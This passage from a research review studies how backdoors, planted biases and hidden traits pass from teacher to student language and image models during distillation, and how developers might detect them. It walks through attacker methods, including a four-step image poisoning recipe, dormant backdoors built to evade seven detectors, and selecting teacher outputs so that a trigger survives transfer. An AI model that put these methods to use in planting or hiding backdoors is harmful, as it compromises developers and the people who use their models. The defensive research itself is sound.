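Some of the high rates partly reflect students losing some of their safety training. A Qwen2.5 student complied with 63 percent of harmful requests when the trigger was present and 45 percent when it was absent. A Mistral student of a Llama 2 teacher complied with 21 percent either way, so it had no working backdoor. In the same models, the French version of the backdoor succeeded on 50 to 69 percent of triggered requests and appeared on less than 4 percent of others. The developer's training settings also affect the success rate. With a method that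 trains only a small set of added weights, a tenfold increase in the learning rate raised the harmful backdoor's success in a Llama student from 23 to 48 percent, while the student's score on a general-knowledge test barely changed.

All of these students learned from logits. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* compares training on logits with training on text, using the same composite method and a planted refusal. The researchers distilled Qwen3 and Gemma teachers on 3,000 ordinary questions. The teachers refused at least 99 percent of triggered requests. Students trained on the teachers' text refused at most 3 percent, about as often as models that had not been distilled, while students trained on logits refused between 19 and 85.5 percent. A slight preference for refusing, like the raised score for "Sorry" in the earlier worked example, leaves little trace in the text. Most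 of these figures come from a single training run, but the gap between text and logits appeared in all four students.

In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in image classifiers trained on the large ImageNet collection. They tested four conventional triggers, such as a small patch added to a picture. The triggers worked at least 96 percent of the time in the teachers but less than 1 percent of the time in students distilled on unmodified pictures.

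The researchers then looked for patterns that many unmodified pictures already roughly contain. One was an arrangement of colors in a four-by-four-pixel square in the bottom right corner. They gave the attacker's label to the 3 to 5 percent of training pictures that came closest to the pattern, and trained the teacher on the result. The attacker can later activate the backdoor by pasting the exact pattern into any picture. This worked in the students 95 to 99 percent of the time, but the rate fell to zero when the developer's pictures did not include the attacker's target class.

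This attack is easier to notice than a composite text trigger because the teacher mislabels ordinary pictures, and anyone who checks the transfer corpus can see those errors. The teachers also lost about two to four percentage points of accuracy.

### When a few prompts contain the trigger

If some of the distillation prompts contain the trigger, a backdoor can transfer even when its trigger is a rare string. Sumit and colleagues measured how much of this transfer comes from the teacher, using 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger. They distilled teachers with 3 or 4 billion parameters into smaller students from the same family: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and Gemma 3 with 1 billion. The trigger was the string "tq", placed either at a random position in the request or always at the end. They trained three teachers for each combination of model family and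 trigger position.

A student that refuses whenever it sees "tq" may have learned that string, or it may refuse whenever a request contains any odd pair of letters. The attack success rate does not distinguish the two. Sumit and colleagues therefore also tested six control strings of the same length: "zx", "qv", "vk", "jx", "wz" and "zq". They define selectivity as

selectivity = refusal rate with the trigger − average refusal rate with the six control strings

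Qwen teachers trained with a randomly placed trigger refused 96 percent of requests containing "tq" and 51 percent of those containing a control string, so their selectivity was 0.96 − 0.51 = 0.45. Their students refused 16 and 19 percent, respectively, for a selectivity of −0.03. A selectivity near zero means the model reacts to the trigger no more than to other odd strings.

Each model answered 120 requests in eight versions (with the trigger, with each control string, and unchanged), eight times per version, for 7,680 responses per model. A response counted as a refusal only if it began with the exact planted sentence. The table gives averages over three teachers and their students. The last column shows the students trained without a teacher, on human-written answers and the planted refusals.

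| Family and trigger position | Teacher's refusals: trigger / controls | Student's refusals: trigger / controls | Teacher's selectivity | Student's selectivity | Selectivity without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 0.96 / 0.51 | 0.16 / 0.19 | 0.45 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Qwen, end | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.44 | under 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama, random | 1.00 / 0.38 | 0.47 / 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
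| Llama, end | 1.00 / 0.71 | 0.97 / 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, random | 1.00 / 0.14 | 0.79 / 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Gemma, end | 1.00 / 0.13 | 0.97 / 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

With a randomly placed trigger, every student was less selective than its teacher. In Qwen, this was because the backdoor mostly failed to transfer. In Gemma, it transferred and became broader, so more of the wrong strings also made the student refuse. With the trigger at the end, the Qwen and Llama students were more selective than their teachers. The Qwen teachers had refused almost any request that ended in two stray letters, while their students learned a narrower rule.

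The last column shows that Llama and Gemma students hardly needed a teacher to learn a trigger at the end. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a model with 1 billion parameters can learn this narrow rule from 150 examples because the trigger always has the same position and similar surroundings. A randomly placed trigger appears in 150 different contexts, and students learned to single it out only with a teacher's help. The experiment's design does not establish this explanation, but the Llama results support it. The Llama students' selectivity was always close to 0.91, although their teachers' ranged from 0.09 to 0.61, so the students seem to have learned the rule from the corpus.

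Qwen's small student behaved differently. When trained without a teacher, it refused only about 10 percent of requests ending in "tq". It refused 62 percent after training on the teacher's text and 95 percent after training on both text and logits. The answer to the 150 triggered prompts was the same refusal with or without the teacher's text, so the rise from 10 to 62 percent must come from the other 2,850 answers, which contain nothing malicious.

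A plausible explanation is that a student can imitate a model from its own family more easily than it can imitate human writers. The student's average training loss was 0.6 to 1.0 on the teacher's text and 1.9 to 2.1 on the human-written answers. Training on the easier text may leave a small model with more capacity to learn the few poisoned examples. If so, the teacher's ordinary answers helped the student learn the backdoor because they were easy to fit. Sumit and colleagues propose testing this by rewriting the human answers in the teacher's style, but nobody has yet done so. They do not attribute the result to Qwen's size alone, because the three families also differ in their pretraining and in how much smaller the student is than the teacher.

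Transfer of the backdoor also depended on the number of triggered prompts. With the trigger at the end, 60 prompts had almost no effect on the Qwen students, 150 were enough to transfer the backdoor, and increasing the number to 300 added little. With no triggered prompts, selectivity stayed within 0.004 of zero in all three families.

On-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores responses that the student writes, needs fewer triggered prompts to pass on a backdoor. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* uses uncommon but natural words as triggers, such as "procure" in place of "order", to make a model answer harmful requests. When 0.5 percent of the prompts contained the trigger, the students' attack success rates ranged from 32 to 72 percent across four teacher–student pairs. The largest pair was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and an 8-billion-parameter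 student.

At 2 percent, the backdoor's success rate was 89 percent in a Llama student trained with on-policy distillation. Three conventional methods using the same teacher gave 53 to 62 percent, and the one that trained on text alone gave 57 percent. On-policy distillation had a false trigger rate of 16 percent, which varied widely between runs, so its lead over the other methods is a little smaller than the difference in success rates.

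The backdoor still transferred when the researchers removed every harmful response before the teacher scored the rest, so the transfer did not depend on the teacher reinforcing harmful responses that the student occasionally wrote. They then averaged the teacher's scores for the triggered and clean versions of each prompt and trained the student on the average, which removed any difference between the two. The student then behaved almost the same on triggered requests as on clean ones. The backdoor had therefore transferred through the difference in the teacher's scores, even on responses that contained nothing harmful.

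### A bias that needs no secret trigger

An attacker may not need control of the teacher. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who can only slip a few examples into the teacher's training data, for instance as a contractor hired to write them. They fine-tuned a Gemma 2 teacher with 9 billion parameters on about 10,000 examples, 25 of which were summaries of product reviews that ended by recommending a fictitious shop called Gibble. The teacher then advertised Gibble in 69.4 percent of its review summaries, and a student with 2 billion parameters, trained on the teacher's text, did so in 76.9 percent. Neither model advertised it in other tasks.

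This is close to a backdoor, except that the trigger is an ordinary task instead of a secret. The behavior transfers through text because the text contains the advertisements. A person reading a sample of the summaries could notice them, but filters for unnatural text, bias detectors and language models used as graders did not reliably catch them.

The researchers say the bias grows stronger in the student. This is doubtful for review summaries, because three repeated runs varied by 7 to 10 percentage points, about as much as the difference between the two models. Their other experiment, which spread 50 poisoned examples over many tasks and tested the models on tasks that neither had trained on, gives better evidence. The teacher inserted the advertisement in 5.6 percent of its answers and the student in 33.4 percent, so a developer who tested the teacher on such tasks would have seen only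 a small part of the problem.

### A clean teacher and a poisoned corpus

Triggered prompts alone are usually harmless if the teacher is clean. Wu, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *How to Backdoor the Knowledge Distillation*, found a way around this for image classifiers. Their attacker cannot change the teacher or the training program, but can add pictures to the public dataset that the developer uses. To make the student mistake deer for cars whenever a red dot is present, the attacker:

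1. changes the pixels of a deer picture very slightly, until the clean teacher classifies it as a car
2. adds the red dot
3. checks that the teacher still classifies the picture as a car, and repeats the process if it does not
4. adds the picture to the dataset with the label "car".

During distillation, the clean teacher answers "car" for pictures with a red dot and other pixel changes, and the student learns to associate the dot with that answer. Afterwards the attacker only has to add the dot to fool the student. The teacher still recognizes a deer in a picture with the dot but without the other pixel changes.

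On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, the trigger worked 99 percent of the time in students that learned only from the teacher's outputs. Ordinary poisoning, which adds the dot and a false label but doesn't otherwise change the pixels, depends on the student learning from the dataset's labels. On the related CIFAR-100 set, its success rate fell from over 80 percent to almost zero as the researchers shifted the student's training from the labels to the teacher's outputs, while the new attack's rate stayed above 70 percent.

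The attack has limits. In the main tests the attacker added one altered picture for every picture in the chosen class, though a tenth as many still gave about 75 percent. Some ways of changing the pixels hardly worked, and the best ones require the teacher's weights. Wu and colleagues did not test language models. For a language model, the equivalent of an altered picture would be a prompt that contains the trigger and is worded so that a clean teacher gives the attacker's answer. Such a prompt could be easy to write, since the attacker can ask for that answer in it, but a person reading the corpus might notice the request.

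### Backdoors that stay dormant in the teacher

In most of these attacks, someone who knew the trigger could confirm the backdoor by testing the teacher. *Taught Well Learned Ill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that such a test would miss. The teacher behaves correctly even on inputs that contain the trigger, but a student distilled from it on clean data does not. (Chen, Li and colleagues are not the group that attacked models through deep-learning compilers.)

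The attacker builds such a teacher by simulating the distillation. An inner step trains a stand-in student to match the current teacher's outputs on clean data. An outer step then adjusts the teacher so that it answers correctly with and without the trigger, while the stand-in student answers correctly only without it. For this adjustment, the attacker has to estimate how a small change in the teacher would alter the trained student. The two steps alternate many times. Before they begin, the attacker optimizes the trigger pattern so that it is likely to survive distillation.

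The trigger worked in less than 2.2 percent of cases in the teachers but in more than 52 percent in the students. Seven backdoor detectors, four that examine the model and three that examine its inputs, also failed to detect the backdoor in the teachers. Chen, Li and colleagues assume that a developer downloads the teacher from a platform that has already checked it, and that check would have missed the backdoor.

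*BackWeak* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation. For many image classifiers, even ones nobody has tampered with, a single pattern can cause errors on almost any picture. The optimized trigger may be such a pattern. The attacker would then mostly be training the teacher to resist it, and distillation would fail to pass that resistance on. If this is right, the same pattern would also fool a student of a clean teacher, and replacing the teacher would not help. The developer would still have been misled, because the teacher's good behavior on triggered pictures would have suggested that its students were safe.

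### Why the results differ

The table sorts the language-model studies by what the prompts contained and what the student learned from, and gives the attack success rates in the students.

| Part of the trigger in the prompts | Student learned from | Study | Rate in students |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or almost none | Text | *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* | 0–3% |
| None, or almost none | Logits | *Pay Attention to the Triggers* | 1–6% |
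| None, or almost none | Text and logits | Sumit and colleagues | 0–2% |
| None, or almost none | Logits | *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* | 7–46% |
| Single words of a composite trigger | Text | *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* | 0–3% |
| Single words of a composite trigger | Logits | *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (Llama 3, Alpaca) | 24% and 63% |
| Single words of a composite trigger | Logits | *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* | 19–86% |
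| Whole trigger, 2% of prompts | Text | *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* | 57% |
| Whole trigger, 2% of prompts | Logits | *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* | 53–89% |
| Whole trigger, 5% of prompts | Text | Sumit and colleagues | 27% and 62% |
| Whole trigger, 5% of prompts | Text and logits | Sumit and colleagues | 16–97% |

Whether the prompts contained the trigger explains most of the variation in how much of the backdoor reached the student. Students trained on the teacher's text learned almost none of the backdoor when the prompts lacked the full trigger, but they learned a good deal of it when the trigger was present, because the teacher then wrote out the planted answer. Students trained on the teacher's logits also learned some of it when the prompts contained only parts of the trigger.

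The main conflict is in the fourth row, where rare strings such as "BadMagic" transferred through logits although the prompts did not contain them, while the other studies found almost no transfer. Part of the difference comes from how the studies counted transfer. Sumit and colleagues counted only the exact planted sentence, while *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* used a language model to count refusals in any wording. The latter paper also searched for the exact sentence and found it in none of the students' responses, including those of the student that refused 85.5 percent of the time. The students had learned to refuse in their own words.

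This does not explain the difference from *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, which also used a language model as judge. The planted behaviors may explain it. A chat model already refuses some requests, so it may take little to make it refuse more, whereas complying with harmful requests goes against its safety training. No experiment has compared the two behaviors under otherwise equal conditions.

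The evidence on student size is mixed, so a developer cannot count on a small student to be safer. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* reports that larger students inherited more of the composite backdoor (69 against 19 percent in Qwen, and 85.5 against 56.5 percent in Gemma). But the larger student in each pair also started from the same base model as its teacher, which may itself have increased the transfer. When Wu and colleagues shrank an image student to about a quarter of its original size, the attack's success rate fell from 95 to about 90 percent. In a single comparison by Sumit and colleagues, a Llama student with 3 billion parameters reacted more strongly to the trigger than one with 1 billion, but was no more selective.

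It is also unclear how far the image results apply to language. The dormant backdoor and the attack on a clean teacher both use optimized changes to pixels, and an attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount as they can a pixel. The idea behind the naturally occurring patterns does seem to apply to language, since composite triggers also rely on features that clean data already contains.

None of these experiments tests whether a backdoored student passes the backdoor on when it teaches another model, which is the step that lets Thompson's attack perpetuate itself. The one-generation results suggest that this would depend on the prompts at each step. The Llama students that refused 97 percent of requests ending in "tq" could probably teach the same refusal if the next corpus also contained the trigger. The Qwen students that refused only 16 percent would produce few refusals for another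 model to learn from. Multiplying the rates across generations would not give a reliable estimate, because a student can be more selective than its teacher, as the Llama students were.

### What a clean test result covers

Testing a teacher and finding nothing wrong does not show that its students are safe. The dormant backdoor does not respond to its trigger in the teacher, and the attack by Wu and colleagues uses a teacher that is actually clean. On unfamiliar tasks, the Gibble advertising bias was rare in the teacher but common in the student.

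A clean student does not show that its teacher is safe either. The SUDO teacher complied with 93 percent of harmful requests, but its student complied with only 2 percent. If the developer took the student's result as proof that the teacher was safe and used the teacher again, a new corpus with some triggered prompts could produce a different result. In the experiments by Sumit and colleagues, the Qwen students' refusals on "tq" rose from 7 to 95 percent when the number of triggered prompts increased from 60 to 150, with the same teachers and the same 3,000 requests. A test of one student is therefore weak evidence about the next one distilled from the same teacher.

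A tester who knows the trigger can still miss the backdoor by putting the trigger in the wrong place. Gemma teachers that had learned to refuse requests ending in "tq" also refused 44 to 89 percent of requests with "tq" in the middle. Their students refused 10 to 14 percent of requests with the trigger in the middle, but 85 to 88 percent with it at the end. Sumit and colleagues recommend testing teacher and student on the same requests, with the trigger in several positions and with control strings. They also recommend training another student without the teacher for comparison, and this student can serve as a control build.

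In practice the developer does not know the trigger, so some defenses modify training. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* proposes one that replaces uncommon words in each prompt with synonyms and has the teacher score the student's response under both wordings. Where the teacher's probabilities differ by more than a set threshold, the student learns from the reworded version. This reduced the attack success rate from 89 to 15 percent. But the method doesn't replace common words, so it would probably miss a composite trigger made of them.

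Training on text instead of logits would have stopped the composite triggers in these experiments, but the student would have lost the extra information that logits provide. It would not have stopped the Gibble advertisements, or a rare trigger that someone had inserted into the prompts. In both cases the planted answers are in the transfer corpus, where the developer can at least look for them.

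## Experiments on traits passed through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from a corpus that never mentions it, an effect they named subliminal learning. If a poisoned teacher can pass on its behavior this way, a developer checking for planted answers could read the whole transfer corpus and find nothing to remove.

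### The number experiment

In the best-known version, researchers give a language model, the teacher, a system prompt (an instruction placed before every request) stating that it loves owls. They then ask the teacher to continue short lists of random numbers. In an example from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the request lists 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, and the teacher continues with 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436. A filter discards every answer that contains anything but numbers in the requested format. The researchers fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. When they ask the student 50 questions such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word," it often answers "owl".

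How often depends on the training. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones, whose number grows with a setting called the rank. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that loved cats. A student with rank 1 named the cat in 87 percent of its answers, but a student whose weights were all trained did so in only 3 percent. With 500,000 lists, both kinds of student acquired the preference strongly. Repeating a small set of lists many times was a poor substitute for new ones. (These figures use the learning rate at which each kind of student acquired the most, so they are closer to a worst case than to an average.)

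Cloud and colleagues found that the preference transferred when teacher and student came from the same base model, but did not transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. They also proved a theorem that suggests why. If teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about.

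A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, illustrates this. Both weights start at 1. The model's score for a certain number is *a* + 2*b*, and its score for "owl" is 3*a* − *b*. Suppose the teacher's preference for owls came from raising *a* to 1.2. Its number score is then 3.2 instead of 3, and its owl score 2.6 instead of 2. The student starts with both weights at 1 and trains only on the number score, which is 0.2 too low. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights in proportion to their influence on that score:

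*a* = 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 1 = 1.02

*b* = 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 2 = 1.04

The student's owl score is now 3 × 1.02 − 1.04 = 2.02, slightly closer to the teacher's, although the training never involved owls. But the theorem covers only the weights. If the owl score were 3*a* − 2*b*, the same step would lower it from 1 to 0.98. And in a student with a different base model, the weights that affect numbers may have no connection with owls.

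### How numbers can carry a preference

A model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, on the way to its output. Adding a fixed list of numbers to them, a steering vector, can change the model's behavior, for instance by making it favor cats. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the student learns such a vector. They first computed the one that corresponds to the teacher's system prompt:

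*v* = average over many prompts of (activations with the cat instruction − activations with a neutral instruction)

They then found that training had shifted the student's activations in a direction similar to *v*. When they removed *v* from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the preference.

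On this account, *v* makes the model mention cats, which a filter can catch, and also slightly changes which numbers the model picks, in ways peculiar to that model. A student with the same base can reproduce those number choices by learning *v*, and it then acquires the preference for cats as well. The account also explains why preferences for some animals don't transfer. When the vector for an animal could not make the original model name it, students did not acquire the preference either.

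The altered number choices seem concentrated in a few places. Schrodi and colleagues compared teachers that had different favorite animals and always chose the most likely next token. The teachers wrote almost identical lists, which differed only at scattered positions called divergence tokens. Excluding these tokens from the training loss largely stopped the trait from transferring. Divergence tokens made up about 10 percent of all tokens in the data from *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026).

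In some small models, the frequency of each number is enough to pass on much of the trait. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced every number in the lists with a randomly drawn one, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. Between 40 and 92 percent of the transfer survived in three Pythia models, and 5 to 36 percent survived in four OLMo models. In earlier experiments with larger chat models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. Therefore, no single statistic of the corpus shows whether it carries a trait.

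### Skills and backdoors

A backdoor is harder to learn than a simple trait like a preference for cats, because the student must learn both a behavior and the condition for it. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested four harder traits, always with a teacher and student from the same base model. The table's last column gives the result for the untrained student or, for the backdoor, for prompts without the trigger.

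| Trait | Transfer corpus | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the outputs of a small random neural network (share of variance explained) | Word lists and answers to ordinary instructions | 0.92 | 0.38 | Almost no valid answers |
| Counting letters | Answers to ordinary instructions | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% |
| Answering in French if the prompt contains a female name | Number lists | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
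| Cheating in a chess game it cannot otherwise win | Number lists | Nearly all games | 58.3% | 10.9% |

The random network experiment shows that a student can learn something its base model could not have known. The task is to predict four numbers from four others, and the teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it. A linear formula fitted to such examples explains 27% of the variance. The student explained 38%, so it had learned some of the network's nonlinear behavior. This worked only when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities. A student trained on the teacher's text learned the answer format but not how the numbers were related.

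For the backdoor, the researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 teacher on 226 prompts with female names and French answers, 226 with male names and English answers, and 2,057 with no name and English answers. The teacher then continued about 200,000 number lists. The researchers discarded the continuations that the unmodified model would also have given and kept the half of the rest most characteristic of the teacher. The student trained on the teacher's probabilities for these roughly 90,000 lists, but only over the 29 tokens that can occur in a number list. The teacher's probabilities for French words were therefore not used in training, unlike the raised score for "Sorry" in the earlier worked example.

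The student still answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with female names from the teacher's training, and on 20.2 percent of prompts with new female names. It never did so for male names. The result varied from 15.0 to 38.8 percent across the three runs. Training on text alone also transferred the backdoor, but it required 4.5 million lists, and the rate peaked at 17.0 percent before falling to 8.5 percent.

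Selecting characteristic answers makes this a favorable case for an attacker. Someone who publishes a ready-made corpus could select answers this way, but a developer who queries the teacher would have no reason to. When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment, the backdoor did not transfer at all if they trained all the student's weights, even though that student matched the teacher's number probabilities equally well.

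These results may explain how the backdoors in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* reached students through logits even though the prompts lacked the trigger. Some of those students also shared their teacher's base model. But they trained on ordinary questions and the teacher's full output distribution, so they could also have learned the backdoor directly from raised scores for refusal words in that distribution.

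Dubiński and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that one steering vector explains everything. A vector they trained directly on the random-network task did about as well as the student on ordinary test inputs. But when they added 0.5 to every input, so that the inputs fell between the whole numbers used in training, the vector's score dropped from 0.39 to 0.11 and the student's only from 0.38 to 0.29, so the student had learned something more general than that vector.

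### When teacher and student have different base models

In June 2026, Blank and colleagues reported that preferences did not transfer between OLMo 3 and Qwen2.5. In October, Tang and colleagues reported significant transfer between models that differed in starting weights, training data, data order, size or architecture. They concluded that teacher and student need not share any of these.

| Study | Teacher and student | Student learned from | Result |
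|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues | OLMo 3 to Qwen2.5, both 7 billion parameters | Text, 10,000 number lists | No increase for cat, dog or tiger |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Qwen3.6 to Nemotron 3 | Text, 11,000 ordinary answers | 9.5% correct letter counts, against 9.3% in a control |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5 to Llama 3.1 | Text, 1 million number lists | Cat in a few percent of answers, against none before |
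| Tang and colleagues | Pythia and OLMo, both directions | Text, number lists | 14% of students exceeded every control |
| Tang and colleagues | 30 pairs of different models | Teacher's probabilities for the student's own text | Transfer in 26 pairs |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers tested. Blank and colleagues used an ordinary setup and checked whether the student's favorite animal changed. Tang and colleagues wanted to know whether transfer can ever happen, so they trained thousands of students with many settings and counted those that exceeded every control. Between Pythia and OLMo, the students that exceeded every control typically gained only 2.5 percentage points in the probability of the animal's name. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students exceeded the controls, and their typical gain was 35.3 points. The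 strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after such long training that the student's general language ability suffered.

The amount of data matters too. The Llama student of Feng and colleagues trained on a hundred times as many lists as the Qwen student of Blank and colleagues, but still named the cat in only a few percent of its answers. A Qwen student trained on the same lists named it in 57 to 80 percent. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the trait as a weak signal the student has to recover from noisy samples. The student needs new samples to average out the noise, because more training on the old ones cannot do this. If the signal is even weaker between unrelated models, 10,000 lists may be too few.

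A small effect could also have gone unnoticed in the June experiment because its baseline was the models' answers before training. The Qwen students named the dog in 5.2 percent of answers, down from 10.1 percent before training, and the tiger in 2.6 percent, down from 8.4. Training on numbers may have made animal answers less common in general, which would hide a slight gain. Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each student with one trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. They also mostly used small models without chat training and fine-tuned their teachers to have the preference, whereas Blank and colleagues used chat models and system prompts. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

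The transfer through probabilities in 26 of 30 pairs probably has a different cause. The texts did not mention the animal, but the teacher still gave its name a higher probability at many positions, and the student trained on those probabilities. When Tang and colleagues excluded animal names from the training loss, almost none of the preference passed from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million. Some transfer remained when the teacher and student were the same model.

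A shared base model thus makes transfer through unrelated text much stronger, but transfer can happen without one. For a developer who trains on text, choosing a student from a different family than the teacher is an easy precaution. This precaution is less dependable with logits, where the teacher from a different model passed on more of the preference than a teacher built from the student's own base in 13 of the 30 pairs.

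### What a review of the corpus can find

Reviewing a transfer corpus is a weaker check than reviewing source code. A skilled reviewer can in principle work out what a program does because the programming language defines the effect of each line, whereas no such definition exists for a list of numbers. Feng and colleagues trained students on the same cat corpus in different ways, and one developed a strong preference while another developed almost none. A reviewer would therefore have to approve the corpus for a particular base model and training method.

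Reading the training data can help when it is in ordinary language. Draganov and colleagues had a teacher with a preference for Catholicism answer everyday instructions, then used a language model to remove answers that hinted at the preference. Feng and colleagues later found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one of every 200 remaining answers. A different model, given the same filtering instructions, rejected about half of a sample of those answers but only 2 percent of the others. When Feng and colleagues filtered a new corpus with that second model, students named Catholicism about half as often, so the transfer was reduced but not eliminated, though this result comes from a single run.

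Reading number lists reveals little, so researchers have tried to examine how a model responds to them. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compared a model's activations on 512 lists from a biased teacher and 512 ordinary ones. The difference in activations showed no sign of the animal. The researchers add that they would probably not have recognized the hidden signals without already having the correct vectors.

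Weckbecker and colleagues tried data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behavior. For a Qwen2.5 student and the dog preference, the 10 percent of tokens with the highest estimates transferred the preference as strongly as the complete corpus did. For the elephant, the method separated harmful from harmless tokens much less clearly. When the researchers ranked whole lists instead of single tokens, the method had almost no effect on an OLMo student except for the dog.

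Even reliable attribution would need examples of the behavior to search for. Locating divergence tokens worked better in most of these tests, but it requires other versions of the teacher with different preferences. A developer who downloaded one teacher and suspects an unknown backdoor has neither the examples nor the other versions.

Testing the student for a suspected trait can also mislead, because the trait may change during distillation. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained students on data from teachers with many different preferences. In 75.3 percent of 900 evaluations, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. For example, one student of a teacher that preferred emerald moved further towards green than towards emerald. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, found that students of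 a teacher instructed to hate cats named the cat as an animal they love in 39 percent of answers, compared with 42 percent for students of a teacher instructed to love cats and 8 percent for the original model.

### Searching for an unknown trait

Since inspecting the corpus reveals so little, some methods look for the trait in the trained student. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) compares a student with several others trained without the trait and lists the words with the most unusual increases in probability. The word associated with the trait was among the top five for all 32 students in the main test. The method suits a trait that amounts to favoring one word, but a behavior that appears only after a trigger may not raise any word's probability in ordinary use.

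In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (October 2026) describe a method that works without a suspected trait or a clean teacher for comparison. The suspect teacher produces several corpora for unrelated tasks, such as continuing number lists, solving math problems and summarizing news. They fine-tune the same base model separately on each corpus and record how its weights change. Their central assumption is that the teacher's trait changes the weights by nearly the same amount every time, whereas the useful skills vary with the task.

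Suppose, with invented numbers, that three corpora move the weights by 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 in the direction of the trait and by 4, 4 and 1 in the direction of a skill. The averages are 1 and 3, so the average change points mostly at the skill. The method divides each average by the variance, which measures how much the values differ between corpora:

Trait: 1 / 0.0067 = 150

Skill: 3 / 2 = 1.5

The result points almost entirely in the trait's direction. In a real model nobody knows these directions in advance, so the method multiplies the average change by the inverse of the covariance matrix. Egan and colleagues prove that this recovers the trait if the trait's effect is much more consistent than that of any skill and does not correlate with the skills.

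The experiments tested the method on Qwen2.5 with ten tasks and several animals. Students trained on nine of the tasks were used to find the direction in the weights, and the student trained on the tenth was used to check it. Removing the direction from the tenth student suppressed its preference for the animal and barely reduced its ability at the task. When the weights were moved far along the direction to find out what it represented, the model began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France.

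The method always produces some direction, whether or not the teacher has a hidden trait, so a person has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues tested it on one model, trained with LoRA at rank 8, and only on animal preferences that the same system prompt had created for every task. They did not test backdoors, which might alter the weights consistently and still go unrecognized, because the amplified model might behave normally without the trigger.

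Egan and colleagues argue that a trait that transfers unevenly is less dangerous because students will not acquire it reliably. The argument is reasonable for a general disposition but less so for a deliberate attack, because an attacker may be satisfied with a backdoor that transfers only through programming data. Such a backdoor would violate the method's main assumption.

### How independent two teachers are

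Diverse double-compiling needs an independent second compiler, but teachers from two companies are not independent if they share a base model. Subliminal learning could also connect them in a less visible way if one company trained its teacher on text written by the other's model, or if both used text from a third model. Experiments with unrelated models suggest that this connection is weak for text unless the two models also share a base. However, a company's records may not show which models wrote its training text.

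Separately developed models can have a lot in common, including their ordinary mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known outcomes. The correlation between their errors was 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. The study suggests overlapping training data and similar chat training methods and architectures as possible causes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This is a problem for a developer, who needs a second teacher about as capable as the first.

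Models can make the same mistake about a hard question without either having been tampered with, so correlated errors are not evidence of a shared backdoor. They do show that agreement between two teachers is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), which covers 15 models from five families, describes cases in which two models both accept a false claim and reject the true one, so comparing their answers would not reveal the error.

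A developer who wants an independent second teacher therefore has to check which base model it came from, which data its makers used, and which other models wrote or filtered that data. Published descriptions of these can contain honest mistakes. Tang and colleagues used a family of small models whose makers said several versions had different random starting weights. They discovered that the weights were the same and had to retrain two of the models before running their comparison.

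## Whether a teacher's weights can be inspected directly

A developer who has no independent second teacher and doubts the published description of the first can still examine the first teacher's weights file. Software auditors examine a program by reading its source code, and if they distrust the compiler, they disassemble the executable into instructions. Disassembly is slow, but auditors know roughly what the program should do, so they can tell that a second password in a login program is wrong regardless of the rest of the code.

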